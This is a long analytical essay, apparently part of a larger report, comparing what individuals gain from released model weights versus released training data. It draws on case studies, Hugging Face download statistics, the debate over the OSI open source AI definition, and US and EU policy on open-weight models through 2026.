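LLaMA is also a useful test because Meta had described its training data, which all came from public sources such as Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub. Anyone with enough chips could have gathered similar data and trained on it. Meta trained the smallest model on a trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes about 29,000 H100-hours, or $86,000 at the November price. The memo's timeline covers seven weeks and lists only one new family of language models trained from scratch, from the AI chip maker Cerebras. Most of the other entries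 are ways of running or fine-tuning LLaMA.

The author predicted that open models would eventually surpass OpenAI's. More than three years later, open models still trail the best closed ones by several months. Public weights let thousands of people take part very quickly, but those people had to wait for Meta, and later for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, to release the next large model.

### Whisper and its missing audio

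OpenAI released the speech-recognition model Whisper in September 2022. Anyone could download the weights. The largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, so it takes up 3 GB at 16 bits and runs on an ordinary computer. OpenAI did not release the training data, which consisted of 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts.

Researchers first tried to match Whisper's training data with existing academic collections. *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023) introduced OWSM, an open model trained on these collections, but its later versions still had at most 180,000 hours of audio. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) came much closer in August 2025, nearly three years after Whisper, with 3 million hours of audio from the public internet.

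Many of the transcripts were bad. Some came from older speech-recognition software, and others were unrelated to the recording. The team tested their filters on a very small model. The model got 37.2% of words wrong with no quality filter. Removing transcripts that repeated the same line cut this to 22.7%, even though that filter discarded 40% of the audio. The finished dataset has about a million hours of audio.

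The table compares their models with English-only or multilingual Whisper models of the same size. It shows the average percentage of words each model got wrong on 14 sets of short recordings and 7 sets of long ones.

| Size | OLMoASR, short | Whisper, short | OLMoASR, long | Whisper, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 20.5 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| Base | 16.6 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| Small | 13.8 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
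| Medium | 12.8 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Large (original Whisper) | 12.6 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Large (Whisper v3) | – | 11.7 | – | 9.8 |

This release changed almost nothing for someone who wanted to transcribe an interview, because they already had Whisper, which was slightly better at the larger sizes and also handled other languages. Researchers gained more because they could now experiment with the training data. Ngo and colleagues published identifiers for the recordings but not the audio, and recommended the data for academic research only.

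Few people urgently needed Whisper's training data while the model worked, but drug companies badly wanted a version of AlphaFold 3 they could use. The three-year wait therefore doesn't show that replacing data is harder than replacing weights.

### AlphaZero released neither

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, had no collection of human games to release because it learned by playing against itself. It used a neural network to suggest moves and a search to look ahead. The network was then trained to predict the moves the search favored and the winner of each game, and the improved network was used to play the next games. Anyone who knows the method and has enough computing power can generate the data.

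DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but not its weights. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run would have taken one TPU, Google's own AI chip, about 41 years. Facebook's copy, ELF OpenGo, would have taken one V100, an older NVIDIA chip, about 74 years. With 2,000 chips, Facebook could do this training in two weeks.

Volunteers built Leela Zero by pooling their computers over several years. Self-play suits home connections much better than training a language model does, because each computer can play whole games alone and send back only the results. The project also trained on games played by Facebook's stronger networks, so it didn't depend only on the volunteers' computing.

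David Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo, which beat ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on about 27 V100s. That is 1.4 chip-years, a fiftieth of the compute ELF OpenGo used. Those 12,300 or so chip-hours would cost $36,000 even at the November price of the much faster H100. Much of the saving came from better methods, such as training KataGo to predict who would own each point on the board as well as who would win, so it could identify which part of a lost game had gone wrong. Wu also reports that several people had used the code to train a strong amateur-level player from scratch in a few days on a single chip.

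Here a small actor could rebuild a superhuman model without the original data or weights. Most Go players still had no reason to, because Wu published KataGo's weights. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the computing needed for later versions at over 15,000 V100-days, about 30 times the original run. Its researchers chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program they could download, and trained an opponent to exploit its weaknesses.

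### Does the pattern hold?

| Release | Public | Missing | Who supplied it, and how soon | Effort | What individuals got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2010 | Labelled images | A good model | Three Toronto researchers, two years | Two gaming cards, six days | A training run they could afford |
| LAION-5B, 2022 | Image addresses and captions | Image-generator weights | Stability AI and partners, months | Large-scale training | Stable Diffusion at home |
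| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Method, experimental structures | Unrestricted weights | Start-ups, ByteDance and MIT, 4 to 6 months; OpenFold, 17 months | Up to $17 million, mostly for data | Models for a large gaming card |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Leaked weights, description of data | Ability to follow instructions | Students and hobbyists, under two weeks | $100 to $600 | Assistants they could run and change |
| Whisper, 2022 | Weights | Audio and transcripts | Ai2 and universities, three years | Filtering 3 million hours of audio | Whisper at once, little more later |
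| AlphaZero, 2017 | Method | Weights and games | Volunteers, then Wu, about two years | 27 chips for 19 days | KataGo at home |

The cases mostly fit the expected pattern. Individuals could use LLaMA and Whisper as soon as their weights became public. With LAION-5B and AlphaFold 3, they had to wait for an organisation to train a model and publish the weights. Publication isn't guaranteed, because an organisation can train on public data and keep the weights private, as Meta could have done with LLaMA and as most closed companies do.

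ImageNet and KataGo are exceptions because training was cheap enough for a few people to afford and the tasks were narrow. An image classifier or a Go program has to do one thing well, while a general assistant has to know about almost everything. Someone with a good dataset for a narrow problem may still be able to train a useful model, as the Toronto team did with ImageNet and the Agaram team did for Tamil translation.

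Cost explains these cases better than whether the data or the weights were released. Public data saves people the cost of collecting it, which was most of the cost for ImageNet and OpenFold3. Public weights save them the cost of training as well. An individual therefore gains most from data when it is expensive to collect and cheap to train on, which is now rare for large language models.

Several of the data cases also depended on weights that were already public. LAION couldn't have filtered 50 billion images so cheaply without CLIP. The Boltz-1 team trained on about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold. OpenFold had produced them with AlphaFold 2's original weights because training a model for that purpose would have cost too much. Leela Zero had Facebook's networks. ImageNet is the only clear example here of public data working on its own, so it's hard to say how much such data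 would have achieved without published weights.

Published methods helped at least as much. Wohlwend and colleagues began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the description in its supplementary material, and nobody could have copied AlphaZero so directly without DeepMind's papers. Developers of leading language models now often keep such details secret. If one of them published its pretraining data but not its training methods, outsiders would probably take much longer than the four months Chai Discovery needed.

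The timing of the LLaMA leak makes weights look especially powerful. It came three months after the release of ChatGPT, which had made millions of people want a chatbot of their own, and Microsoft researchers had already published the fine-tuning method LoRA. The same files might have attracted far less attention in 2020. Alpaca and Vicuna also relied on text from OpenAI's models, so their makers had a good source of fine-tuning data as well as the weights.

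All six releases are famous, partly because people did so much with them. Many public datasets have never led to a well-known model, and many models on download sites have hardly any users. Considering only famous releases probably makes the data cases look better than they should, because one person can use an obscure set of weights that suits them, while an obscure dataset may go unused for years until someone with enough chips takes an interest.

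## Who uses released models and datasets, and has capability spread?

Releases such as LLaMA and Stable Diffusion showed that individuals can do a lot with published weights, but not how many do. The best figures on ordinary releases come from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their models and datasets. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in its Spring 2026 report. Almost all the other statistics count files, downloads or tokens rather than people, so they are only indirect evidence of who has become more capable.

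### Three million models and a million datasets

Hugging Face published three reports on its site in 2026. Constellation Research quotes the Summer report, and theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) gives more of that report's figures. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), summarises the Fall report. The table combines the three. A derivative is a model made by fine-tuning, quantising or otherwise altering another model.

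| Report | Models | Datasets | Derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Over 2 million | Over 500,000 | Over 113,000 |
| Summer 2026 | 2.96 million | 1 million | 151,448 |
| Fall 2026 | Over 3 million | About 1 million | Over 170,000 |

Datasets have been multiplying faster than models. Between January and August 2026 their number rose by 41%, against 22% for models.

Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, and by the summer it had 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama. The totals depend on what counts as a derivative. The Spring report also gives a figure of over 200,000, which includes every model with Qwen among its tags.

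Most models on the site have hardly any users. In the Summer figures, 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times ever, while 1.5%, or about 44,000 models, received 99.2% of all downloads. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, the pages that each hold a model, a dataset or an app.

### What a download measures

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models. It defines a download as any request to Hugging Face's servers for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads "a very noisy metric", but the best one available.

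Automated testing inflates download counts. Each time programmers change AI software, a test system may download a small model to check that everything still works. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, test it with an old 125-million-parameter model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Download counts also miss some users, because a host with thousands of customers may show up as a single download, and some people get their models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

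The most downloaded model in 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, years-old model that makes embeddings for search software. It received about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or 119 per registered user of the site. Nearly all of these must have come from programs repeatedly fetching the same file.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) uses a stricter count. Hugging Face provided its download history from June 2020 to August 2025, with at most one download counted per user, per model, per day. The total was 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models, only 1.4 times what all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone received in seven months by the looser count. Most of the paper's analysis also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because automated systems tend to keep downloading old models long after people have stopped using them.

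Longpre and colleagues counted 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads. The Summer report's percentages imply that only about 426,000 models had that many a year later. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so either several hundred thousand models disappeared from the site or the two studies counted differently.

The Spring report also appears to be wrong in crediting the 200 most downloaded models with 49.6% of all downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' paper, that percentage belongs to 2,875 models, each of which was among the top 200 in at least one week. Even so, downloads are very unevenly distributed across models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026 and found that the top 100 received 53.4% of that group's downloads.

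### Who are the independent developers?

According to the Spring report, the share of downloads credited to independent developers rose from 17% to 39%. These developers are the people who uploaded the models, not those who downloaded them, so the rise is not good evidence that individual users have gained ground on companies. The figure also covers only the 2,875 popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined in more detail.

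| Who uploaded the model | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Most of the increase came in 2023, just after the release of Stable Diffusion, when hobbyists began publishing thousands of small adapters for drawing in particular styles. Unaffiliated users' share then levelled off.

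Many popular uploads repackage other people's models in a more convenient form. Three groups that mostly do this, for example by quantising models for home computers, received over 22% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Three of the ten most downloaded repositories of all time are called "fav_models", "misc" and "dependencies". Judging by their names, these are folders of files that somebody collected for their own software.

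Repackaging lets far more people run large models on gaming cards, but it also means that an individual can have a large share of downloads without having trained anything. Some individuals do make popular models of their own. In the Spring report, individual users ranked fourth among the sources of newly popular models, behind large organisations.

These figures don't show where downloaders live or what they do for a living, so they can't be used to count, for example, students in poor countries who download models. Longpre and colleagues assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered, so a Qwen model counts as Chinese whether it is downloaded in Hangzhou or Lagos. For privacy reasons, they assign no country to individual uploaders. Their finding that China's share of recent downloads reached 17.1% and overtook America's describes who supplies models.

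### Small models and large ones

Among models whose size theCUBE Research gives, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. Much of the small models' share comes from search models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which can't hold a conversation.

Lambert and Brand left such models out and counted only those that generate text. About 75% of the downloads were still for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a third were for models with 7 to 9 billion. An ordinary gaming computer can run a model of that size. Automatic testing probably inflates this figure too, since testers prefer small models.

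The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Longpre and colleagues take this as a sign of growing inequality between a few "power users" with powerful hardware and typical developers without it. That may be right, but the median would also stay low if most people only needed a small model for searching or sorting documents, and download counts don't show whether they could have run a larger one.

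The difference is also smaller among popular models. Small models have more total downloads partly because there are many more of them. According to the Spring report, a typical top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as one with more than 100 billion.

### Renting open models

People mostly use large open models through hosts, so the number of tokens that hosts process is a useful check on download counts. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that the company's service handled between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from 31% at the start of that period to 78% by late November.

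Customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. These figures imply that the average closed-model token cost about ten times as much as the average open one. Nagle and Yue (2025), cited by Longpre and colleagues, had earlier estimated that closed models accounted for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If the two sets of figures are comparable, open models have greatly increased their share of usage and made a smaller but still large gain in revenue share.

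Token counts also don't measure how many people use a model. OpenRouter classified its customers' access keys by their behaviour, such as how often they called tools and how quickly one request followed another. Keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but 21% of requests. In October, their average request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for keys that behaved like people typing. Agent conversations averaged 112 turns, compared with six for human ones. If each turn is one request, the average agent conversation uses about 460 times as many tokens as the average human one.

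The rise of open models on OpenRouter could therefore come from a fairly small number of programmers and companies that switched their agents to cheaper models. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because the service mainly appeals to people who want to switch between models. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude through an ordinary subscription never appear in its data. Longpre and colleagues considered using the data but decided against it, partly because it overrepresents models that people can't easily get elsewhere.

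### Datasets beside models

A fair test of whether people get more from weights or data would compare the use of a dataset with the use of the models trained on it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for FineWeb, Dolma or NVIDIA's Nemotron data.

The closest evidence on who uses released models and datasets is a short analysis of research papers. *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?* (Wolf and Ríos, 2026) covers 6,524 papers that Hugging Face featured in 2025. Among the twenty most-referenced organisations and individuals, models had about four times as many references as datasets.

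This evidence for weights is weaker than it looks, because Hugging Face had about 3.4 models for every dataset in January 2026, and researchers may refer to models more often mainly because there are more of them. Across all the papers, Wolf and Ríos counted 9,154 different models and 3,206 different datasets, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. They also describe their method very briefly. Unsloth, an account best known for quantised copies of other people's models, ranks near the top, which suggests that some "references" may be copies that link to a paper rather than papers that used the model.

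More than a third of the dataset references are to MTEB, a collection of tests that researchers use to evaluate embedding models, not to train them.

NVIDIA publishes both weights and datasets under the Nemotron name. *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that 145 papers at a major machine-learning conference cite Nemotron, but gives no separate figures for weights and datasets. It describes researchers using the weights for comparison and the datasets for training and adaptation.

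Robotics is the clearest case of heavy dataset use. Hugging Face had 1,145 robotics datasets in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, compared with about 5,000 for text generation. 凤凰网 reports that the two most popular, from the Chinese company AgiBot and Peking University, each had more than 900,000 downloads in a recent 30-day period. For comparison, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a well-known language model, had 2.44 million downloads in total. These counts call for the same caution as model downloads, because a laboratory may download the same recordings for every training run.

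The pattern is similar in science. From January to 20 November 2026, people published 18,400 new scientific datasets on the site, up from 4,200 in the same period of 2025. The number of new scientific models grew more slowly, from about 6,200 to 14,800.

Both fields fit the earlier finding that data adds most where existing weights are weak. The web has few recordings of robot arms picking up cups, so roboticists have to make their own and have good reason to share them. Hobbyists can also record and share data using Hugging Face's free robotics software, but most of the large collections still come from companies and universities.

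People seem willing to use language models without their training data. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, the share of downloads that went to models with public training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 and before to 39.8% by 2025. Users might have preferred to have the data as well, but the most capable models didn't come with it.

Even accurate download counts would understate what public datasets contribute, because they leave out people who use models that others trained on the data.

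### Does using a model make people more capable?

Someone can use a model every day without being able to do anything new. The best way to find out whether a model makes people more capable is to give it to some people and not others, then compare what they achieve.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the whole set, a difference that was not statistically significant.

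The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though again not significantly. Too few people finished, about four in one group and five in the other, to rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at coaching a beginner.

The trial didn't test released weights. But the best models of the time made so little difference that open models, which were a few months behind, would probably not have done much better. Laboratory work requires manual skill, suitable equipment and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, and downloading a model provides none of these. Writing software or making pictures requires much less beyond a computer, so the result may not apply to people who want to do those things.

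Image models provide strong evidence that released weights let many people do something new, in this case something harmful. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two public sites for versions of image models adapted to depict a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women, and many of the descriptions indicated that the models were meant for making sexual imagery. The targets ranged from celebrities to people with small followings on social media.

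Like other download counts, these don't show how many people used the models. Still, thousands of people must have made or used them, and making one took only published weights and a few photographs of the victim. Few of these people could have trained an image model from scratch on a public dataset such as LAION-5B. The harm is easier to measure than most benefits, because the adapted models are posted on public sites under descriptive names, while someone who uses an open model to sort invoices leaves no public record.

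Internet scans give some idea of how many people run models rather than just download them. *Silent Brothers* (2026), a study by researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using models at home, that were open to outsiders. It found roughly 175,000 in 130 countries over about ten months. The sample is unusual because most owners keep their machines closed, and some machines may have been counted more than once because home internet addresses change. Still, the scans show that people run these models in most of the world, and that many of them lack the skill to do so safely, since a stranger can use an exposed machine at the owner's expense.

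### Who benefits most

Mozilla gives two examples of small groups that use AI where companies see little profit. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis. The cassava model is small enough to run on the phone, so farmers don't need a signal, a fast computer or a subscription.

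Neither example depended on publishing a huge dataset. In the Māori case, the licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them, and the models are worth having because of the local speakers' data. But these groups also had people who knew how to collect recordings, train a model and maintain it. The farmers benefit without those skills because someone else has put the model into an app.

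Researchers have also gained a lot. At the most recent of each of the three main AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to the Fall report. Open weights let a student look inside a model, alter it and publish a result that others can repeat, which paid access doesn't allow. However, these researchers already have unusual skills, and many can use a university's computers.

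Released weights have probably narrowed the gap between skilled people with little money and skilled people with a lot. There is much less evidence that they have narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled people. Someone who can't install a model or judge its answers benefits mainly when another person builds a product for them, and that product could equally well use a closed model.

How much a user gains by paying for a closed model depends on the work. In a software engineering test from the Fall report, as reported by 凤凰网, the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each completed 69% of the tasks, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 completed 70%. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5. A programmer with a small budget therefore loses very little by using open weights. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash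 scored 13%, and most other open models scored below 10%. A small research team doing such work would gain far more by paying for the closed model than by downloading an open one.

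## Why do the definition of open source AI and the law treat weights and data differently?

People download models whose training data is secret, but they disagree about whether developers should call those models open source. The label helps companies win users, and the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has defined open-source software since the late 1990s, published a definition of open source AI. To meet it, developers must release a model's weights and code, but if they can't share some of the training data, they can describe it instead of releasing it. At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla, had endorsed the definition by that December, as Cassel (2024) reported in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*. Critics thought OSI had given up the most important requirement,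 that developers release the training data.

### The "preferred form" test

The argument depends on a rule written for ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, which a computer can run but people can barely understand. A company could give away only the binary and claim to be open, so OSI's software definition requires the form of the program that a programmer would prefer to modify, which is nearly always the source code. With the source code, a programmer can see how the program works, change a line and rebuild it, often in minutes.

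No single part of a model allows all of this. People usually start from the weights to change a model's behaviour, but they need the training data to know what it learned from. Removing the influence of some of that data takes enough computing power to train the model again.

OSI decided that the preferred form of a model has three parts: the weights, the code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information". This last part must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes:

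| Training data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Explain where to get it |
| Obtainable: other people supply it, perhaps for a fee | Explain where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, medical records | Describe it in detail |

The definition itself is looser about public data, since it requires only a list of the data and where to find it. Even so, most well-known open-weight models don't meet it. When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed because of missing components or restrictive licences. Kimi K3 would presumably fail too. Both sides therefore agree that publishing weights alone doesn't make a model open source, but they disagree about models whose developers describe all the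 data and release only some of it.

### Is training data a model's source code?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is a neural network's source code because it programs the network. On this view, training is like compiling, and publishing only the weights is like publishing only a binary. Schneier would call models released this way "open weights" rather than "open source".

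The comparison works well for inspection. Russ Allbery (2025), a Debian developer, made this case on the project's mailing list. He accepted that weights are enough for some modifications, but pointed out that nobody can read them to find out how the model's developer built it or labelled the data. For example, a company might train a model to praise its own products. With the data, people could write tools to search for the cause, and could retrain at least the smaller models without it. This depends on the company publishing the data it actually used, which outsiders would struggle to confirm without a training run of their own.

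In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Bradley Kühn (2024) objected that the public can't reproduce a model without its training set. Kühn blamed OSI for writing a definition that existing models could meet, which favoured the companies that built them. But Kühn wasn't certain that every model must have freely licensed training data, and expected experts to need at least a decade to work out where to draw the line.

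The comparison works less well for modification, because a binary is very hard to change usefully, while thousands of people have fine-tuned weights. In an OSI forum thread called *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, told critics that nobody rebuilds OLMo or Pythia from scratch just to replicate them, the way Debian rebuilds software packages. Retraining is expensive and doesn't produce identical weights, so people fine-tune the existing model or train a new one that they hope will be better.

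OSI also had legal reasons for not requiring developers to release all their training data. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and according to All Things Open, European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. Public data can also become unavailable. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, which its hosts took down after a copyright complaint. If the definition always required public data, a complaint like that could mean a model no longer counted as open source, even after people had used it for years.

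In *Debate over “open source AI” term brings new push to formalize definition*, Simon Willison (2024) was disappointed that the definition exempts data but called the exemption pragmatic. No model trained only on openly licensed data came close to the best open-weight models, so a stricter definition would have excluded every popular one. Willison mostly wanted the label to make clear what people may legally do with a model.

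The Free Software Foundation treats whether a model is free and whether to use it as separate questions. FOSS Force (2025) reported that the foundation would call a medical model nonfree if its developers withheld the training data, but accepts that using it to diagnose disease could still be ethical. This seems a sensible way to treat hospital records, though it gives developers less reason to publish the data they could share.

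### What people do and what they are free to do

Maffulli described what people currently do, while the critics mostly defended what people should be free to do, so both can be right. Few people have a reason to pay for retraining a model they can already download. Other members of the forum replied that the ability to rebuild a model still matters, and that researchers had used open datasets to find test questions in the training data.

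People also retrain models with different data, as researchers did when they left out hazardous biology. Maffulli accepted that this could be worthwhile, for instance to fix a security problem when retraining costs less than working around it. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers must make retraining possible when few users can afford it.

In *Back to basics*, posted on the Linux news site LWN, pabs (2025) argued that free software should give later recipients the same access as the author. Another reader, danielthompson, thought the preferred form for modifying a model depends on the change. In their view, filtering the data and retraining would be better for removing a model's misogyny, while training the existing weights on more examples might be enough to correct its neglect of some group. This reader admitted that open weights and open training data currently gave them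 similar abilities, since they could neither store the training set nor pay to train on it. They still wanted developers to publish the data because computing might become affordable later.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argued in *Open-Access AI* that weights alone allow only tinkering. They wrote that without the data, outsiders can't give a model a new architecture or take it in a truly independent direction, so even a brilliant engineer couldn't have used Llama 2 to build a rival to Llama 3. Cursor has since built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which shows that outsiders with a lot of money can do far more than tinker. Without that much money, an engineer who had Llama 2's training data still couldn't have built a model close to Llama 3.

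In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), OSI says weights have immediate value but warns that users who can't see the data or code may be unable to fully audit or improve a model. Version 1.0 of the definition remains current as of December 2026, but OSI has started a two-year fellowship that will explore possible revisions, according to its *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*.

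### Debian's unfinished vote

Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, allows only software that meets its free software guidelines into its main archive. OSI took much of its original definition from those guidelines. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), to keep models out of the archive if they were released without their original training data and training program.

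In an appendix published by Debian, Zhou expected that almost no useful existing model would qualify. Early free-software programmers could write a program such as the text editor Emacs and call it free, but individuals and volunteer projects can't easily train a large model, so they were defining something they couldn't make themselves. Zhou thought users would lose little, since they could still download models from elsewhere, and Debian's servers wouldn't have to carry packages of more than 10 GB.

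Another developer, Aigars Mahinovs (2025), asked whether training data is still the preferred form if using it takes 100,000 H100s for a month. Renting those chips would cost about $210 million at the November price. His example is extreme, at more than ten times the computing used for Kimi K2.5. The objection is much weaker for a small model that someone could retrain for a few hundred dollars.

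Sam Hartman suggested judging each model by how its own developers modify it. If they fine-tune a base model, the base model and the fine-tuning data would be enough. If they have a better form that they keep private, the model wouldn't qualify. This seems the most faithful version of the original test, because it gives outsiders the same starting point as the developers. But it could let a developer rely on someone else's base model without knowing how that model was made. Mahinovs preferred to endorse OSI's definition. At the other extreme, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) would have kept a model out of even Debian's "non-free" section unless its developers had obtained all the training works legally and honoured their licences.

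Zhou (2025) withdrew the proposal in May 2025 after the discussion exposed questions that people had overlooked. In *Withdrawing my option*, Hartman (2025) did the same and regretted that the community wasn't ready to vote. Debian's list of votes still showed the resolution as "withdrawn" in September 2026. By then the developers had voted separately to let contributors use generative AI "responsibly", as Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reported. Debian's volunteers can therefore use models to help write software, even though the project hasn't decided whether it can ship those models.

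### What governments regulate

Governments worry more about what people can do with a release than about what counts as source code. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the study as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

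NTIA focused on weights largely because of the same properties that make them useful to individuals. People who can cheaply adapt a model and run it privately can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see this or take the weights back. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify either restricting open weights or permanently ruling out restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including by measuring how quickly open models catch up with closed ones.

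The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some duties without requiring them to publish their training data. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about their architecture and use. Their developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because authors can learn very little from public weights about whether a developer used their work. These duties began in August 2025 and still apply in December 2026.

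To get the exemption, a model must have a free licence. Terms that require larger businesses to buy a separate licence disqualify a model. Kimi K3's licence sets conditions for larger companies, so the model probably wouldn't qualify.

A developer's legal duties depend partly on how much computation went into training the model. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. At 10²⁵, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the open-source exemption no longer applies. A person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which the Commission generally takes to mean that it used more than a third as much computation as the original training. At the November price, that much computation would cost about $68,000 for a model at the lower threshold and about $4 million for Kimi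 K2.5. Cursor used roughly nine times the amount of computation needed to reach a third for Kimi K2.5, but an individual fine-tuning a downloaded model will almost never come close to a third.

Compute is easier to measure than capability, but it's an imperfect substitute. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5's training compute is below the systemic-risk threshold, even though the model is nearly as capable as GPT-5. As training becomes more efficient, more models this capable will fall below a fixed threshold.

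Policymakers have treated data as dangerous in itself mainly in biology. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some biosecurity researchers have proposed restricting access to a small share of new biological data, such as data linking changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, while keeping most of it public.

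Restricting data makes more sense here than it would for web text. A training run of 10²³ operations costs about $205,000, which a small company could afford, so scarce data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. But the restrictions would have to come before publication. Copies of the Pile still circulate on file-sharing networks years after its hosts removed it.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

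Kimi K3 made open weights an urgent political question in the United States. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered action against open models, possibly including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation. On 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed after initially holding back, but Anthropic did not sign.

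The signatories argued that open weights let small organisations build on advanced models without training their own, and prevent a few suppliers from controlling the market. They accepted that nobody can recall released weights, but thought that defenders needed capable models as much as attackers did. They also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. Together, these measures would help small groups much more than data alone. In the letter, the companies do not promise to publish the data behind their own models.

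That omission weakens the letter's comparison of open weights with open-source software, whose transparency has helped people find and fix security flaws. Nobel and colleagues had already pointed out that the comparison only partly holds. Outsiders can test a model's behaviour, but without the training data they often can't find out why it has a flaw.

Dario Amodei replied three days later in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop criminals from using them or foreign governments from training dangerous models in secret. He proposed tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

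Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disagreed that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He feared that someone might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The signatories' case rests largely on experience with software, where defenders can often fix a flaw quickly, so it doesn't settle the question for biology. Amodei proposed testing each model before release rather than assuming either outcome.

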